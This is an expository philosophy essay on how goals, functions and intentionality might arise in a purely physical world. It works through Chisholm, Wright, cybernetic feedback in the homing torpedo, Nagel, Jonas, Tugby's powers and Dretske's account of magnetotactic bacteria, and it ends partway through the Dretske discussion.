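# How goals and intentions could arise in a purely physical world

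## What a physical account of aims must explain

Teleology (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is explanation by what something is for or what it aims at. Such explanations are hard to avoid in everyday life and in biology. We say, for example, that a falcon dives in order to catch a vole, a heart beats in order to move blood, and a shopper walks to the bakery in order to buy bread. The laws of physics relate a system's state at one time to its states at other times, but do not single out any state as its goal. A naturalist account of aims tries to explain how physical systems can have them, using only facts that do not already involve aims or meaning.

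People have long disputed whether such explanations belong in science. Plato placed the purposes of living things in the mind of a divine craftsman, while Aristotle placed them in the organisms themselves. Darwin's theory of natural selection explained adaptation without a craftsman, and people have disagreed ever since over whether it eliminated purposes or gave them a scientific basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists four suspicions about talk of purpose that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified: that it invokes a special life-force, requires later events to cause earlier ones, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that lack them.

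The worry about time applies most directly to aims. A physical cause must exist and come before its effect, but the shopper has bread on the supper table only after her walk, so having it there can't cause the walk. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby replies in *Teleology* that an end can explain something even if it never comes about. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case no future cutting could have caused the blade to be sharpened. This reply removes the need for backwards causation but leaves a harder problem. Whatever explains the shopper's walk must be present when she walks, and she may never get the bread, since the bakery may be shut. A physical account must therefore identify which present fact about her makes having bread her aim.

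### Objects that need not exist

The philosopher Franz Brentano held that mental phenomena are directed at an object and that nothing merely physical is. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, and it covers more than intending to act. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm turned Brentano's claim into one about sentences. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, but he could not have sat in his tub without a tub. Similarly, a horse can want feed that nobody is going to bring.

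Chisholm gave three marks of an intentional sentence. Some intentional sentences use a name or description, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is an example. Others contain a clause, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false, as in "James believes there are tigers in India". The third mark is that swapping two names or descriptions of the same thing can make a true sentence false. In 1944, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man.

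This last mark matters a good deal for aims. In Colin McGinn's *The Objects of Intentionality*, a man doing target practice points his gun at what he takes to be a tree stump but is in fact his father. In one sense he is aiming at his father, but he raises the gun because of the stump he thinks he sees, which does not exist.

Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis is that we can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but to describe believing or wanting we need either such sentences or special terms that we need nowhere else. We can replace "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" with a statement about which keys produce which slip, so it is not a counterexample. We could also avoid an intentional sentence about a man who takes something for a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but this is consistent with the thesis because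 we don't need that phrase to describe merely physical things.

This shows that an aim is not an ordinary physical relation between a system and its goal, since such a relation requires both to exist, but it leaves open whether some arrangement of physical facts could amount to an aim. Chisholm allowed that the simple expectancies of infants and animals might be describable in non-intentional terms, and he rested his case on the fact that nobody had managed to translate all intentional language into such terms. That failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most naturalists want to explain the underlying nature of mental states, and that people can be good at recognising water without being experts on what water is.

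### Function, goal, preference, intention

Arguments about ends often go wrong simply because people confuse terms such as "function" and "goal". A coat peg has a function, which it performs just by staying in place. A heat-seeking missile is goal-directed because its behaviour tends toward an end state, and feedback turns it when the target turns. A single device's goal can also differ from its function. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recalls a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, that a weapon might be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

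None of this settles whether the missile *prefers* a hit to a miss. A preference ordering ranks possible states or prospects from better to worse for an agent, and an agent can have one without doing anything, as when someone would rather it rained tomorrow. An intention is a state that commits an agent to a course of action. The shopper may prefer bread to crackers all week but only on Thursday form the intention to buy some.

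Function needs the most care, since one theory of it underlies a large family of naturalist accounts of the mind. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts meet both conditions, since moving blood is a consequence of having a heart, and animals have hearts because hearts move blood. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not why people have noses, so the second condition excludes this accidental use.

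Unfortunately, Wright's formula also counts effects that are not functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current runs through him because of his grip, and his grip persists because it lets the current through. By Wright's formula, the function of his grip is then to let electricity run through him, which is absurd. Wright conceded the point and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, now requires the consequence to be a "virtue", which for naturally selected traits means an adaptive consequence.

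Other philosophers repaired the formula by specifying that the process is selection. Karen Neander's 1991 definition says roughly that the function of an organism's part is to do whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce (counting help to relatives) and so caused natural selection to favour the genes underlying it. This effect is the part's *selected-effects function*. The man's grip has none, because there was never a population of competing grips.

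The repair also drops Wright's first condition, which allows the definition to account for malfunction using history alone. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands did and selection favoured them for it. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs evolved for flight, and counting that older selection would imply that every penguin's flipper is malfunctioning.

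Selection can explain why a gland exists and what counts as a malfunction, but a gland with a function does not want anything. An account of how a creature can want something needs a further theory. The usual next step is to use functions of this kind to explain what mental states are about.

### Aims as rankings of modelled states

One proposal for that further theory is that a system has an aim if it models possible states, ranks them, and acts because of that ranking. If $m(a)$ is the state that the system's model attaches to an action $a$, then the shopper sets out because she ranks $m(\text{walk})$, in which there is bread for supper, above $m(\text{stay})$, in which there are crackers. All the causes of her trip exist before she leaves the house, so the future loaf is not one of them. When she is unsure what will happen, she has to rank prospects instead of single states, and under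 suitable conditions numbers can represent such a ranking.

That is the attraction. But each part of the story needs explaining in its turn.

For the shopper to have a model, some pattern in the shopper's brain has to be about the bakery being open, rather than about the smell of the street or nothing at all. Philosophers use the word *content* for the situation that a representation describes or that would satisfy a desire. A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, since the bakery may have closed last week, in which case the pattern is wrong.

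Suppose neuroscientists find a quantity in a woman's brain that is larger for bread than for crackers. It might measure how much she likes each food or how much she dislikes it, and we can't tell which from its size alone. That presumably depends on how the quantity affects what she does. If so, we can't explain her ranking of the two foods without also explaining how it is connected to her actions.

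To see why "because" is needed, suppose she has the model and the ranking, but a fire alarm drives her out of the house and the way to the assembly point runs past the bakery. She is walking toward bread and would rather have it than not, but her walk isn't aimed at bread, since the ranking played no part in causing the walk.

The model and the ranking also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move an agent to change the world to match them. When the shopper finds the door locked, she should drop her belief that the bakery is open, because it is false. Her desire for bread is unsatisfied rather than false, and the locked door gives her no reason to stop wanting bread. A system with only the first direction of fit would never do anything. A weather forecast, for example, models tomorrow in detail but does not rank the possible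 outcomes.

Tugby mentions an older, related suggestion, which Adams explored in 1979 and Faber in 1986, that goal-directed systems always contain internal representations of their goal states. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems hardly seem to represent anything. A thermostat has a setting, but we would need an argument to show that the setting is *about* a warm room. A defender of the ordering proposal can reply that thermostats are goal-directed but have no aims in the fuller sense. That seems a fair reply, though it means giving up hope of a single theory that covers everything that homes in on a target.

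### Six tests

Any theory of aims has to get certain cases right, and six requirements cover most of them.

1. The aim can fail.
2. Its object can be absent.
3. The aim is determinate: there is a fact about which outcome the system is after.
4. Trivial systems, such as stones, do not qualify.
5. The aim helps to explain behaviour.
6. The explanation smuggles in no aims.

The first three are hard to explain in the case of a cat that the philosopher Israel Scheffler described in 1963. The cat crouches at a mousehole, but nothing comes out. Unlike a cat that pounces at a mouse and misses, it may be waiting for a mouse that isn't there. An observer can't identify the cat's goal from the outcomes its behaviour reliably produces, because crouching produces none here, and the cat could crouch the same way to wait for a bird.

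The natural repair, which defines the cat's aim by what it would do if a mouse appeared, fails in two ways. Scheffler noted that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching there for cream. The conditional can therefore be true when the aim is missing. Tugby adds a case in which the owner produces some salmon just as the mouse comes out. The cat ignores the mouse, so the conditional is false even though the cat had been waiting for a mouse.

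The ordering proposal handles this case rather well. The cat may rank cream above a mouse, but its model does not connect crouching at the hole with getting cream, so the rank of cream does not explain why it keeps crouching. This answer depends on the claim that the cat's model contains a mouse, rather than food or a small moving thing, so the cat's aim is only as determinate as the content of its model.

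An observer can describe any physical system as following a ranking of outcomes. A stone pushed a little way up the side of a hollow rolls back to the bottom, which fits a ranking that puts the lowest position first. More generally, if the observer assigns 1 to what a system actually does and 0 to everything else, the system always gets the maximum score. To exclude stones, then, the proposal must require the ranking to be something in the system that helps produce its behaviour, rather than only a description supplied by the observer.

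Some theorists do not want the exclusion to be strict. The biologist Daniel McShea and colleagues hold that goal-directed behaviour arises when a larger surrounding field steers the things inside it, and they apply this to both living and non-living systems. Critics have found the theory too permissive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A theorist who accepts that permissiveness can still be right about a great deal, but has changed what the word "goal" refers to.

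The notebook ranking also fails to explain what the stone did. The observer worked out the ranking from the stone's behavior, so it cannot be the reason for that behavior, and it does not help the observer predict new cases. By contrast, a friend who knows that the shopper wants bread, and that she thinks the supermarket sells it, can predict that she will go there if the bakery is shut.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the account must not rely on the mental terms it is meant to explain. Chisholm tested this requirement on expectation, which he thought the most likely of all intentional states to have a purely physical definition. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. His expectation might be defined as a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil, or that not meeting her would disrupt, where "fulfil" and "disrupt" stand for something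 like reinforcement and shock. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, in which case the state would not be fulfilled. He might meet a stranger and take her for his aunt, and the state would be fulfilled anyway. Or he might be standing in the railway station believing it is the bus terminal, in which case meeting his aunt there would surprise him. Every attempt to repair the definition brings in what Jones takes, believes or is looking for, which are terms the definition was supposed to replace.

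Appeals to a designer run into the same difficulty. Defining a missile's goal as whatever its engineers intended is good enough for some purposes, but as Tugby observes, it explains one teleological notion by another, and the engineers' intentions still need to be explained.

Chisholm extended the complaint to phrases like "ready for" and "behaves appropriately to", which sound like plain reports of behaviour but are intentional. The word "error" is suspect for the same reason. A machine that corrects its errors must be departing from some standard, and a naturalist must explain in physical terms what makes that the standard.

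## Goals as self-correction: the homing torpedo

A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, and in the 1940s a group of scientists took this ability as a physical model of having a goal. A ray of light and a marble in a bowl seem to pursue goals but presumably don't, so they are a useful starting point for judging the proposal.

### A ray of light and a marble

Light travelling from a lamp above a pond to a coin on the bottom bends at the surface. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat explained the bend by proposing that light follows the quickest path. Light moves through water at about three quarters of its speed in air, so a bent path with more of its length in the air takes less time than the straight line, even though it is longer. This explanation makes it seem as if the light compared the routes before leaving the lamp.

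However, the same path follows from what happens at the surface, whether or not there is a coin. Picture the light as a wave whose straight front meets the water at a slant. One end of the front enters the water first and slows down while the other end is still moving fast through the air, so the front swings round. In the time $t$ that the far end takes to reach the water, it covers a distance $v_1t$, while the near end covers only $v_2t$. These distances are sides of two right-angled triangles with the same hypotenuse, namely the stretch of surface between the two points of entry, and so

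$$\frac{\sin\theta_1}{v_1}=\frac{\sin\theta_2}{v_2},$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the ray's angles from the vertical in air and in water. A ray that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 32. The coin's position is not in the equation, and if someone moves the coin, the ray carries on and misses it.

Light takes a path whose travel time is *stationary*, which means that a very slight change in the path makes almost no difference to the time. This path isn't always the quickest. On a deeply curved mirror, for example, light can take a path that is slower than the ones bouncing off neighbouring points. An observer who thought light preferred speed would have to say that it preferred slowness in this case.

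Mechanics has a similar principle, the principle of least action. The path of a thrown ball makes the quantity

$$S=\int (T-V)\,dt$$

stationary, where $T$ is the ball's kinetic energy and $V$ its potential energy. This condition is mathematically equivalent to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration at each moment. Tugby notes that principles of this kind often strike people as quasi-teleological. But since the same motion follows from a law that mentions no optimum, the optimum is not evidence of an aim. (The equivalence doesn't prove that things obeying local laws have no aims, since a shopper's body obeys them too.)

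The marble is a harder case than the ray because, like the stone in the hollow, it recovers when something disturbs it. Much of the later argument is about how to avoid counting it as goal-directed.

### Steering by error

The torpedo came into philosophy through war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in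 animals and machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. The definition leaves out the object's internal structure. The paper then divides behaviour into two kinds, divides one of those in two, and continues in this way for four divisions in all.

| Division | The side they divide further | The side they leave |
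|---|---|---|
| Is the object the source of the energy? | a torpedo under its own power | a thrown stone |
| Is the behaviour purposeful? | a torpedo homing on a ship | a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide it on the way? | a machine following a moving light | a snake striking too fast to adjust |
| Does it involve prediction? | a cat running to where a mouse will be | an amoeba following a source |

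"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed toward a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but denies that every machine is purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving toward any final condition, and a gun has a use but can fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is *intrinsically* purposeful.

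Rosenblueth and colleagues explain the torpedo's pursuit of a ship by negative feedback. Signals from the ship, such as the sound of its propellers, reach the torpedo, and the difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship controls the rudder. The future collision doesn't have to act backward in time, because the present error causes the turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism.

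Some arithmetic shows how the correction works and how it can go wrong. Let $e_n$ be the heading error after $n$ corrections, and suppose each correction removes a fraction $k$ of the error. Then

$$e_{n+1}=(1-k)\,e_n.$$

A torpedo that starts 16 degrees off with $k=0.5$ has errors of 8, 4 and 2 degrees after its next three corrections. If $k=1.5$, the errors are -8, 4 and -2, so it swings past the ship each time, but by less. If $k=2.5$, the errors are -24, 36 and -54, and after two more corrections the torpedo is pointing more than 90 degrees away from the ship. It misses, although every correction was in the right direction. The error shrinks only if $k$ is between 0 and 2.

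Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When a patient who looks normal at rest tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The idea was exciting because it connected purpose to engineering and to something a doctor could observe at the bedside.

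The equation also describes a marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup. The syrup makes the marble's speed proportional to the force on it, and near the bottom this force is proportional to the marble's distance $x$ from the bottom. So $dx/dt=-cx$ for some constant $c$, and the marble loses the same fraction of its remaining distance, $k=1-e^{-c}$, every second. If that fraction is a half, a marble that starts 16 millimetres from the bottom is 8 millimetres away after one second, 4 after two and 2 after three. If the equation is what gives the torpedo a goal, then the marble has a goal too.

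The marble differs mathematically from the torpedo in one way. A badly tuned torpedo swings more and more widely, but an undisturbed marble can't, because growing swings need a supply of energy and the marble only loses it. But a bridge deck in a steady wind can also develop growing swings, and nobody thinks the bridge has a goal it is failing to reach.

The 1943 classification excludes the marble at the first division, because the marble's energy came from the hand that pushed it. But the same test classes a soaring bird as passive because the air holds it up, even though the bird may well be looking for food. Wiener and Rosenblueth do not seem to have relied on the test for long. Tugby reports that in a 1950 paper they accepted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as simple cases of goal-directedness.

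### Keeping the marble out

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define more exactly what makes a system like the torpedo goal-directed. On his account, a system is directed toward a state $G$ if, when one part changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of $G$, the other parts change so as to keep it in $G$ or bring it back. His favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot, her kidneys remove more water, and if she sweats, they remove less while her muscles release some into the blood.

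Two properties sum up behaviour like this. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances along the way. The marble is both. It reaches the bottom from any side, and still gets there if someone flicks it on the way down.

Nagel didn't want to accept the marble, because then nearly everything that settles into equilibrium would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. He therefore added a condition, adapted from Gerd Sommerhoff, which he called *orthogonality*. The variables that control the system must be independent, in the sense that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at that moment. In the marble's case, its position and the laws of motion together fix the force pushing it back. In the torpedo, by contrast, an engineer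 can cut the wire between the sensor and the rudder, and then any rudder angle is compatible with any heading error. (Nagel made the same point about unhooking a steam engine's governor.)

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau asks which variables this condition requires to be independent, and finds a counterexample to each answer. If any two variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets the condition, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it meets the condition too. If those forces must also work in coordination, the condition excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the water content separately.

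Nagel's last version allows the system itself to link the disturbing and restoring forces, provided that the laws of nature alone do not link them. The torpedo seems to meet this condition, since cutting a wire breaks the link. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets it too. If someone smashes the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back to where it was, so the link depends on the bowl's structure just as the torpedo's depends on its wiring. Requiring a complicated link doesn't help either, because a pendulum can be made as complicated as we like. Bedau imagines one whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

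His argument works against the condition as Nagel states it, but the torpedo also differs from the marble in having a sensor reading that can be wrong. A loud decoy to the left can make the torpedo turn left when the ship is on its right. The marble's position determines the force on it directly, without any reading that could be wrong. This may be why the torpedo seems a better candidate for having a goal, but to use the difference, a naturalist has to explain what makes a reading wrong rather than merely different.

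Bedau thinks the missing ingredient is value. Suppose an animal has a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but now its settling is good for the animal, and it belongs to a goal-directed system. This fits many cases, but a torpedo left over from a war may home in on a fishing boat even though hitting the boat is of no value to anyone. The proposal is also difficult for a naturalist to accept. Bedau says that X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own, and he allows that his proposal might mean giving up on naturalism.

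Some theorists count the marble as goal-directed too, and McShea's idea of a surrounding field makes this fairly natural. The sound spreading from a ship is such a field, and it explains the torpedo's persistence, since a torpedo that strays is still surrounded by sound. The bowl and gravity do much the same for the marble. On this view, the interesting question is how strongly goal-directed each one is.

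One way to measure goal-directedness is by a system's persistence and plasticity. Nagel thought that a system was more goal-directed the wider the range of changes it could compensate for, and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite similarly considered the range of conditions in which it could reach its goal. More recently, Jonathan Lee and McShea have tried to analyse goal-directedness in terms of persistence and plasticity. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mistakes in action* that Lee and McShea's cases range from bacteria to people. An experimenter can disturb a system in many ways and count how often it recovers, without knowing what is inside it.

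The score depends on which disturbances the experimenter includes. A marble recovers from every push that leaves it in the bowl, while a torpedo may lose a ship that gets out of range. If she includes only disturbances like these, the marble scores higher. If she also moves the goal, the torpedo does better, although the marble can also follow its bowl if the bowl is moved slowly. Such scores can help compare two torpedoes or two bacteria, but they are less useful for deciding whether a marble has a goal, because the experimenter must name a goal before she can count recoveries.

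### Missing targets

Suppose the torpedo hits the decoy. It seems natural to say that the torpedo was aiming for the ship and failed. But if its goal is whatever sends the signals that guide it, then the decoy was its goal and it succeeded.

Explaining goals as self-correction is even harder when the target doesn't exist. Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist and so can't send signals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. In both cases there is a goal, but no feedback from it and no route to it, let alone several.

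Even a successful run doesn't show whether the torpedo's goal is to reach the ship, to destroy it, to reach the loudest noise, or to make the signals in its two underwater microphones equal. Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. For example, Larry Wright described plankton that rise and sink each day. By shining lamps into the water, an experimenter can find out that they are keeping the light around them constant. This identifies the goal of the behaviour but doesn't show why natural selection favoured it. Okasha thinks it was probably because the behaviour helps the plankton avoid predators.

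When applied to the torpedo, though, this method eventually removes the ship from the description of the goal. A decoy shows that the torpedo follows noise. An engineer could then feed artificial signals straight into the microphones and show that the torpedo needs only a difference between two signals, not a noise outside. Each experiment favours the candidate closest to the sensors. The resulting description might be right for a torpedo, but a similar description of a knight's goal would be odd.

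One reply is to define the goal by what the system *would* do. Tugby considers a dog pawing at the closed door of a cave. The dog would presumably leave if the door opened, but like the cat that ignored the mouse, it may change its mind at the last moment, perhaps because the air outside is freezing. One could add "provided its goal stays the same" to the definition, but that uses the word "goal", which the definition was supposed to explain. Adding "in ideal conditions" is not much better, since the ideal conditions seem to be just those in which the dog's goal doesn't change.

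### The officer and the pilot

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued, against the cyberneticists, that a process is goal-directed because a program starts and guides it, and that feedback only makes it more precise. An organism's program is largely genetic, though learning can modify it. Since the program exists before the process begins, it can encode a goal that the process never reaches, which is how the salmon can seek a stream that isn't there.

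Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal. Okasha has a more basic doubt about whether genomes are really programs. Whether a gene is active often depends on its surroundings, so the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that sets everything else going. The torpedo is also a problem for Mayr's account. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) recounts Mayr's observation that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the target. But people write programs for their own purposes, so Nahas thinks that calling the genome a program leaves open the same question of whose purpose it serves.

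The philosopher Hans Jonas made this question the centre of his attack on cybernetics in the early 1950s. When a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is hers and the torpedo is her instrument. Jonas saw no reason to think that replacing her with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder would transfer the purpose to the regulator or to the torpedo as a whole. If the pilot was only following orders, the purpose was her commander's, and so on until we reach somebody who cares about the outcome.

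Jonas thought that caring begins with metabolism. A stone or a torpedo goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but an organism has to work to stay alive, by continually taking in matter and energy. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct the wider case that Jonas built around this idea. He argued, for example, that scientists stopped explaining nature by purposes as a matter of method, which doesn't prove that nature has none. He also argued that because humans evolved, it would be strange if only humans had purposes.

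One could accept most of this and still think that physical science can explain need. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, agrees with Jonas that feedback is not enough, but argues that organisms have another kind of circular causation, in which the parts maintain each other and so maintain the whole. Jonas doubted any such account could work. He believed we recognise purpose in other living things only because we are alive and experience it ourselves.

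The pilot example shows that steering a torpedo is not the same as caring where it goes. It is weaker as an argument about where goals come from, because needing something is different from aiming at it. A plant needs magnesium without obviously aiming at it, a soldier may aim at a victory even though winning it will kill him, and a shopper may prefer bread to crackers without needing either to survive the evening. Even if only things with needs can have goals, we would still have to explain how a creature comes to have one goal rather than another.

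### Representation or projection

Okasha concludes from these failures that a system's behaviour does not settle what its goal is, so we should stop looking for goals in behaviour alone. He also points out that the supposed examples have little in common. Understanding how a tadpole turns into a frog does not help us understand how a salamander grows a new leg or how a salmon finds its stream. People are often not very persistent and give up on a goal after a while, yet everyone counts human action as goal-directed.

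He sees two possible solutions. One is that goal-directed processes share something inside the system, most plausibly an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the process. The representation need not be conscious. A system could compare it with the actual state of things and act to reduce the difference. The other is that people project goals onto these processes. Humans readily see purposes where there are none, and perhaps the tadpole and the salmon are alike only in reminding us of somebody trying to do something.

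Projection certainly happens, for example when someone credits a *Portia* spider with planning its route. These spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the ground before they set off. But Okasha reports that, in experiments, the spider was found to follow a simple rule based on where it sees horizontal lines, which happens to lead it round the obstacle. Explaining the detour by a plan would therefore be wrong, however well the explanation fitted that one hunt.

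The torpedo's error signal is inside it and helps cause it to turn, unlike a ranking in an observer's notebook. But the signal registers only the current error. A simple torpedo has no representation of the ship after an explosion, or of a left turn it could make but doesn't, so it has no modelled states to rank. A torpedo that predicts the ship's path is closer to having such a model, because part of its machinery corresponds to a place the ship hasn't reached yet. It could keep steering for that place even if the ship had stopped. But predicting where the ship will be doesn't involve ranking one outcome above another.

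Hill and colleagues prefer not to build representations into the definition of goal-directed behaviour. They think biologists should first describe such behaviour and then investigate what produces it, and they emphasise that it can be mistaken. Their main example is blood clotting. Injury activates platelets only indirectly, through a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. This sequence is a *marker* for injury, and because platelets can encounter it without an injury, blood sometimes clots when it shouldn't.

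The sound of propellers is a marker in much the same way, so the account explains how a decoy works. Biologists can also test it without first deciding whether platelets have beliefs. But a mistake, like an error, needs a standard. Hill and colleagues base theirs on the organism's need to act effectively in its environment. They leave aside the debate over whether such standards are natural, which a naturalist who wants to explain aims has to address.

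### Are goals basic?

Tugby concludes that the reductive project faces serious problems, and that we should accept directedness as a basic feature of the world. His model is a *power*, such as salt's power to dissolve in water, which a cube of salt has even if it stays dry forever. Tugby holds that powers point toward their effects by nature, and that a goal-directed system is one whose characteristic powers are plastic and persistent. On his view, a homing missile that misses still had the power to destroy its target, and that power made destroying the target its goal.

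Tugby's argument against reduction is partly about what makes claims like "the dog would leave if the door opened" true. If the dog's goal makes them true, the reductionist can't use them to define that goal. If something else does, the reductionist has to say what it is. Tugby grants that there may be an answer but doesn't think it is obvious.

The torpedo's circuit seems to settle which claims about what the torpedo would do are true. An engineer can work out from the circuit diagram how it would respond if the ship turned, and the diagram shows only voltages and hinges. A dog's brain presumably settles such claims about the dog, though nobody can yet derive the dog's behaviour from it. But the circuit makes many of these claims true, including some about decoys, and the reductionist still has to say which of them fixes the goal.

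But powers don't obviously solve that problem either. The torpedo has the power to hit a decoy as well as a ship. Tugby considers a doctor who seems to have the power both to heal and to murder. He replies that a benevolent doctor has only the power to heal in any immediate sense, although she could acquire the power to murder if her character changed. That may be true, but her benevolence consists largely in what she wants for her patients, which is what we were trying to explain.

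Tugby's view also faces the problem of the marble. He holds that electrons and salt have directed powers but not goals. Missiles differ from them in having plasticity and persistence, but these come in degrees, and he is inclined to count even systems with rather little of either as having goals. Critics have also complained that a basic "directedness" is no easier to understand than the powers it is meant to explain. Tugby answers that a power is directed at a *type* of event, such as dissolving, and that types exist even if nothing of that type ever happens. Philosophers who don't already believe in such abstract objects may be reluctant to accept them just to explain torpedoes.

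Impossible goals are the hardest cases for Tugby. Someone might try to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, or a mathematician might spend years trying to prove a false conjecture. It is hard to see how the mathematician could have a power to prove it, since no proof is possible. Tugby suggests that the spaceship's speed may exist as a type that nothing in our universe can have, but he doubts that this works for logical impossibilities and leaves open whether they need a separate account. An inner representation would handle both cases more easily, because people can represent things that cannot happen. But a naturalist would then have to explain what makes something in the mathematician's head about the conjecture.

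## Goals and information: two bacteria

If something in a mathematician's head is about a conjecture, some physical fact presumably makes it so. One candidate is information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, set aside what messages mean and measured only how closely two things vary together. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is

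$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that $X$ is in state $x$ while $Y$ is in state $y$. It is zero when the two are independent. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

This definition doesn't mention minds. In *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli gives the example of a compass needle. Each end could be a north or a south pole, which would make four combinations, but physics allows only two, so each end carries one bit of information about the other.

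The needle also shows why mutual information alone can't make one thing about another. Such correlations are everywhere, and they are symmetric. The wind carries exactly as much information about a weathercock as the weathercock does about the wind, but nobody thinks the wind is about the weathercock.

### Swimming north to the mud

Some marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. The earth's magnetic field turns the cell like a compass needle. As Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains, the field lines slope, so a cell that swims along them ends up in the mud, where there is little oxygen. In the northern hemisphere this means swimming toward magnetic north. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby the right way round, the bacteria swim up instead of down, and the oxygen kills them.

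It looks as if the magnet has fooled the bacteria. The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to say in purely physical terms what their mistake was, and he began from a relation that he called *indication*. A signal $R$ indicates a state of affairs $C$ if and only if

$$P(C\mid R)=1,$$

provided that certain background conditions hold, which he called channel conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Dretske's own exception. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them, and then a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate a visitor.

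Indication can't be false, as the squirrel example shows. Once squirrels ring doorbells, the probability of a visitor given a ring is less than one, so a ring doesn't indicate a visitor at all. Theories on which a mental state is about whatever causes it have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Jerry Fodor's example of a state that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. Such a theory seems to imply that the state is about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head, so that a man who "sees" a dog after a blow to the head is right.

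In 1986 Dretske proposed that a representation has the *function* of indicating something. A fuel gauge is supposed to indicate how much petrol is in the tank, even when it is stuck at full. In nature, Dretske thought, a state gets such a function when selection or learning recruits it to indicate a condition $C$ and to cause some bodily movement. If the state later occurs without $C$, it is wrong. Selection favoured magnetosomes because they led earlier bacteria to oxygen-free water. A bacterium near the bar magnet is therefore in a state that is supposed to indicate oxygen-free water but fails to.

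But Dretske saw that the same history supports a different description. The function of the magnetosomes may instead be to indicate the direction of local magnetic north. The bar magnet changes that direction and the magnetosomes follow it, so on this description they are working correctly and the bacterium is unlucky. Selection can't distinguish the two functions, because magnetosomes led the ancestors to the mud *by* lining up with the field, so any cell that benefited from one also benefited from the other.

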